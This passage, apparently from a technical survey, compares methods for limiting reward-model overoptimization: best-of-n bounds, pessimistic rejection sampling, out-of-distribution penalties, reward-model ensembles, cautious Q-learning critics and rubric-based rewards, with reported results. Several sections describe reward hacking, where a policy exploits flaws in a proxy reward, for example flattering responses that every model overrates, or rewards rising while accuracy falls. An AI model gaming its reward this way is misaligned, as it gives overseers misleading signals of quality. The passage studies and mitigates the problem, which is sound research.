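The first term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the selected responses can be up to n times $\varepsilon^2$. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the true reward falls in this way. At the best n, the bound is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms. With C = 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.10, while $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is 0.03.

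### Pessimism by rejection sampling

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, closes this gap by sampling approximately from

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{s(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ is the cut-off score, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below the cut-off get no weight, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

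This distribution maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The divergence equals $(C_\pi - 1)/2$, where $C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient of the new policy. The average size of the scoring error under a policy is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon^2}$. The penalty is therefore pessimistic in that it grows with this bound, but it does not estimate the error of any particular score.

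The algorithm runs in three steps:

1. It draws n responses, scores them and finds the $\lambda$ at which their average weight is 1.
2. It goes through the responses in turn and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. It returns the first response that it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an extra sample from the base policy.

For four equally likely responses scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3, with $\beta = 1$, the cut-off is 2/3 and the weights are 0, 1/3, 4/3 and 7/3. The acceptance probabilities are 0, 1/7, 4/7 and 1, and the algorithm returns the top response about 58% of the time.

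With scores between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $1 + 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the algorithm can therefore make a response at most 11 times as likely as before, however many samples it draws. A fault in 1% of responses can increase to at most about 11% of the output, whereas best-of-256 would select a faulty response 92% of the time in the earlier example. Softmax weighting at the same temperature could make a rare response up to about 22,000 times as likely.

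With the right $\beta$, the algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The right value depends on C and $\varepsilon$, which developers usually don't know. A poor choice of $\beta$ lowers the guaranteed performance, but adding samples cannot push performance below this lower level.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base policy, plus or minus about one point.

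| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1% | 12.4% |

Pessimism gave a clear benefit only with the weakest reward model, and even there it did little more than undo the damage. The team chose the best $\beta$ for their algorithm but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, so the table does not show whether pessimism beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. On harder maths problems and on multiple-choice questions, most differences were within the margin of error.

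The team attributes the small differences to every answer being either right or wrong. In that case, the ideal policy draws from the correct answers in their original proportions, and the team's theory implies that best-of-n with the right n is already close to optimal. They expect a larger gap when quality comes in degrees. A developer could also use the linear weights instead of softmax weights in the supervised loss, but in these experiments the team only selected answers at inference time.

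### A reply in defence of best-of-n

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block prove a result more favourable to best-of-n than the one by Huang and colleagues. The two results do not conflict, because the later one changes three definitions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Average true reward | Win rate against the base policy under the true reward |
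| Reward model's error | Mean squared error of the scores | Share of pairs of ordinary samples that the scores put in the wrong order |
| Coverage | The average ratio C | The better policy's probability in excess of M times the base policy's |

The third quantity is

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - M\right\}\right].$$

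This quantity is roughly the share of the better policy's probability that can't be matched if no response may become more than M times as likely. For a policy that samples only from the best 1% of responses, it is 0.84 at M = 16 and 0 at M = 100.

Writing $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ for the share of misordered pairs, they prove that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the better policy's by at most about

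$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}} + \mathcal{E}_{M}, \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

No selection rule can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times the minimum of $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M$ over all M. Best-of-n with the right n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The result comes mostly from measuring win rate instead of average reward. The hard cases for average reward involve a few rare responses with very high true rewards. Suppose the best response is worth 10, the next best is worth 1, and only 1% of base responses are worth 1 or more. Picking the second instead of the first lowers average reward by 9 but win rate by at most one percentage point.

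The right measure depends on the use. Comparisons do not determine the scale of a reward, which is a reason to prefer the win rate. But the win rate penalises a disastrous response no more than a slightly inferior one that loses the same comparison, so it is a poor measure where rare disasters matter. The bound is also loose for real reward models. If the scores misorder 10% of pairs and the constant factor is 1, the bound's first term is already above 1 at n = 5.

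Best-of-n can still fail at large n under these definitions, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws n samples and picks one at random from the top n/M. The random choice from the top four of 64 in the previous section is this rule with M = 16. As n grows with M fixed, the rule approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the base policy's responses, and it never makes a response more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy. They prove that the variant is also optimal for win rate and that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse by that measure.

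The variant needs no cut-off calculation or rejection step. For training, a developer could keep all n/M top responses, which gives the same gradient on average as keeping one of them at random. The developer must still choose M, and the paper contains no experiments.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Both of these rules limit how far selection can move from the base policy, but they don't identify which scores are doubtful. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead penalises individual responses that appear to be out of distribution for the reward model.

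They take the activations at one layer inside a frozen reward model and train a small second network to predict them. The training data are the base policy's own responses to ordinary prompts, without quality labels. The second network predicts well on responses like these and badly on unusual ones, so its squared prediction error can serve as a penalty:

$$s_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = s(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2,$$

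where $T$ is the vector of activations, $P$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write the answers and OASST to score them, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512. All the results are for answers selected at inference time.

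| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues say the combined rule's accuracy on GSM8K rises steadily with n, but the table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak. Without the penalty, the drop is 7.7 points.

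On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and selecting the most familiar response worked best, so for those tasks a developer would do better to replace the reward model than to penalise its scores. InferenceTimePessimism's largest gain on GSM8K also came with this reward model, OASST. There is much less evidence that pessimism helps a good reward model.

Some of the penalty's benefit may come from detecting formatting errors. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format from first in the reward model's ranking of 1,000 answers to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Comparing the penalty with a simple format check would show how much it detects beyond formatting.

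At n = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's activations and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. Larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error but lowered the final accuracy by about one to four points, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well.

A penalty on unfamiliar responses cannot correct scoring errors on familiar ones. If a third of the base policy's responses flatter the user, flattery is familiar and receives no penalty. In repeated training, the developer would also have to refit the predictor on samples from each new policy, or the penalty would apply to the policy's improvements because they are unfamiliar.

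### What ensembles can and cannot detect

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty where the models disagree. Averaging works well only if the models make different mistakes. If J models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

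*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the effective number of independent models as $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$, where $J$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models never raises the effective number above two. In the normal example, averaging four models raises the true reward of the best of 16 from 1.25 to 1.58 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.39 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

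Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they do not share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that any pattern $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt can be added to the true reward and subtracted from every model's error without changing any score. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether flattering responses are better or every model overrates them.

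Measuring the errors that models share requires an outside judgment of quality, which has errors of its own. If developers estimate each model's error by subtracting a trusted judge's score from the model's score, any noise in the judge's score appears in every estimate and looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges with independent errors. Developers estimate each model's errors once against each judge, then take the covariance between the two sets of estimates, which cancels the judges' noise. This works best when the two judges are very different, such as a program that checks answers and a separate language model.

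*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and in selecting answers at inference time. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the members made similar errors.

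*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit for a policy trained by reinforcement learning with language models as evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one. But after long training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as had happened with a single evaluator.

Penalising disagreement has the same blind spot, and it did not prevent the collapse in Kim's robot experiment.

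### More cautious critics

For a critic, separating selection from evaluation does more than correct a reported score, because the corrected score becomes a training target. Double Q-learning keeps two critics, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. One chooses the next action and the other evaluates it:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a'), \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q_B(s',a^*).$$

In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, this cuts the average excess from 1.54 to zero, because the errors in $Q_B$ don't affect which action is chosen. If some actions are better than others, the target tends to be too low, since the action with the highest $Q_A$ is sometimes an inferior one, and $Q_B$ then estimates that action's lower value. Two critics trained on the same data also share errors, which the method does not remove.

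#### The minimum of twin critics

Many current methods for continuous actions use the lower of two critics' estimates for the policy's next action $a'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\{Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\}.$$

If the action is the one that $Q_1$ scores highest of the ten, the lower estimate is only about 0.05 too low on average, because the two biases nearly cancel. If the policy picks the action without regard to either critic's errors, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56. With fresh errors at every backup and a discount of 0.9, that underestimate accumulates to about 5.

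#### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and three colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning in 2020 for training on recorded data. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

$$\alpha\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a_{\text{data}}) - y\big)^2.$$

The first term pushes down the scores of all actions, and pushes hardest on the highest scores. The second pushes the recorded action's score back up. If an unrecorded action scores 3 and the recorded one scores 1, the penalty pushes the unrecorded action's score down and the recorded action's score up, each with a force of $0.88\alpha$. The penalty keeps changing the scores until the ordinary loss balances it. It lowers the scores of good unrecorded actions as well as bad ones, so $\alpha$ sets how much possible improvement the developer gives up for safety.

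#### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning fits the value of each state to the recorded actions with an uneven squared loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \begin{cases} \eta\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2 & \text{if } Q(s,a) \geq V(s), \\ (1-\eta)\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and then trains the critic on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Suppose the recorded actions in a state score 0 and 1 equally often. With $\eta = 0.5$, the fitted value is their average, 0.5. With $\eta = 0.9$, it is 0.9, close to the better action. But if both actions are really worth 0.5 and the difference is an error, the value is now too high by 0.4. The method therefore still favours recorded actions that the critic overrates. It also leaves the scores of unrecorded actions uncorrected, whereas conservative Q-learning lowers them before any later selection.

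### Correcting a critic with human interventions

In some robot training, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. If the attempt then succeeds, an ordinary critic passes the reward back through the whole attempt, including the robot's mistakes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the takeover to correct this.

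One method first trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. In each attempt where a person takes over from the robot, it looks for an earlier point where the estimated progress drops, and treats the steps from there until progress recovers or the person takes over as a mistake. At the takeover, it compares the critic's scores for the robot's intended action and the person's action. If the robot's action scores higher, the critic has ranked them wrongly, so the method subtracts the difference from the training targets of the mistaken steps. The subtraction grows from 5% of the difference at the start of the mistake to 100% at the end. A separate loss pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

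These changes raised the training system's average success across five tasks on a physical robot arm from 58.0% to 82.5%. They also reduced the share of steps under human control during training from 47.1% to 32.3%. Success on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. After 30 minutes of training on an insertion task, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the policy loss.

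The original system already used the minimum of twin critics, yet on the mistaken steps its estimates exceeded the reward that followed by 0.02 to 0.11. The corrected critic's estimates fell below that reward by 0.04 to 0.15, and on four of the five tasks they were further from it than the original estimates. But the observed reward includes the effect of the person's rescue, so it overstates what the robot would have earned alone, and the corrected critic may underestimate by less than these figures suggest. The rise in success is also consistent with the earlier point that ranking actions correctly matters more than estimating their exact values.

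### The cost of underestimation

A critic whose estimates are too low can also damage training, because the policy may avoid actions it needs to try. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) found this in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* when they shrank the policy network in simulated control tasks, sometimes to 1% of its original size, and kept the critics at full size. Performance fell, the critics' estimates dropped, and the policies' actions became less varied.

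Part of the drop in performance came from the data that the small policies collected. A full-sized policy also did worse when trained on a smaller policy's data, and the smallest policy generally improved when trained on a full-sized policy's data. Using the average or maximum of the two critics' estimates instead of the minimum often restored much of the performance. On one task, small policies trained this way did better than a full-sized policy trained with the minimum.

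This problem arises when a policy collects its own training data. With a fixed dataset, a cautious critic limits improvement but does not make the data worse. Repeated sampling and selection falls between these two cases. If pessimistic scoring ranks familiar responses higher in one round, the next round's samples will contain fewer unfamiliar responses, including good ones that the reward model could have learned to recognise.

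### Labels where selection needs them

Better labels can correct wrong scores, rather than just limit their damage as caution does. The usual remedy for overoptimization is to collect new human judgments of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, which is slow and expensive. Choosing which outputs to label can reduce the cost. Only about 15 of 1,000 random responses score above the 98.5th percentile, but about 620 of 1,000 best-of-64 winners do. Labelling winners therefore gives about 40 times as many judgments in the region that determines the next selection, but it requires generating and scoring 64 times as many responses. Some random responses are still necessary, or the reward model may lose its ability to recognise ordinary bad ones.

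New judgments do not remove a bias the judges share, such as a preference for agreement. When a program can check the answers, its checks avoid that bias and can also show which of a reward model's high scores are wrong. But as the earlier examples showed, most of the answers accepted by a checker with a 1% error rate can still be wrong on very hard problems.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

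Their theory concerns the ideal softmax policy. If the true reward and the proxy score are both uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 under the base policy, and $q(u)$ is the true reward of a response with proxy score $u$, the policy's average true reward is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

At low temperatures, errors at the highest scores matter far more than other errors. Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests that keeping bad responses out of the top scores matters more than ordering the good ones, although they conclude that a reward model must above all distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. With perfect scores, the average true reward at temperature 0.1 is 0.90. Reversing the order of the best 10% of responses lowers it only to 0.89, whereas giving the worst 1% the highest scores lowers it to 0.81.

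GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The team then scores a pool of responses from strong models, takes the top two, and asks GPT-4.1 to add or refine criteria that separate them. Repeating this focuses the rubric on differences between very good responses. For one medical question, two answers tied, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, which was to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. An ordinary reward model trained on the strong models' responses might instead learn to recognise their style.

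The rubrics were used to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, not to select data for supervised training. The table gives win rates against a stronger version of the model. "Great" pairs come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, "good" pairs from a weaker Gemini model, and diverse pairs from several strong models. The last column shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of high-quality responses, with ties counted as wrong.

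| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | Agreement on high-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

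GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, give more independent evidence, and they rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training runs, the performance of policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it.
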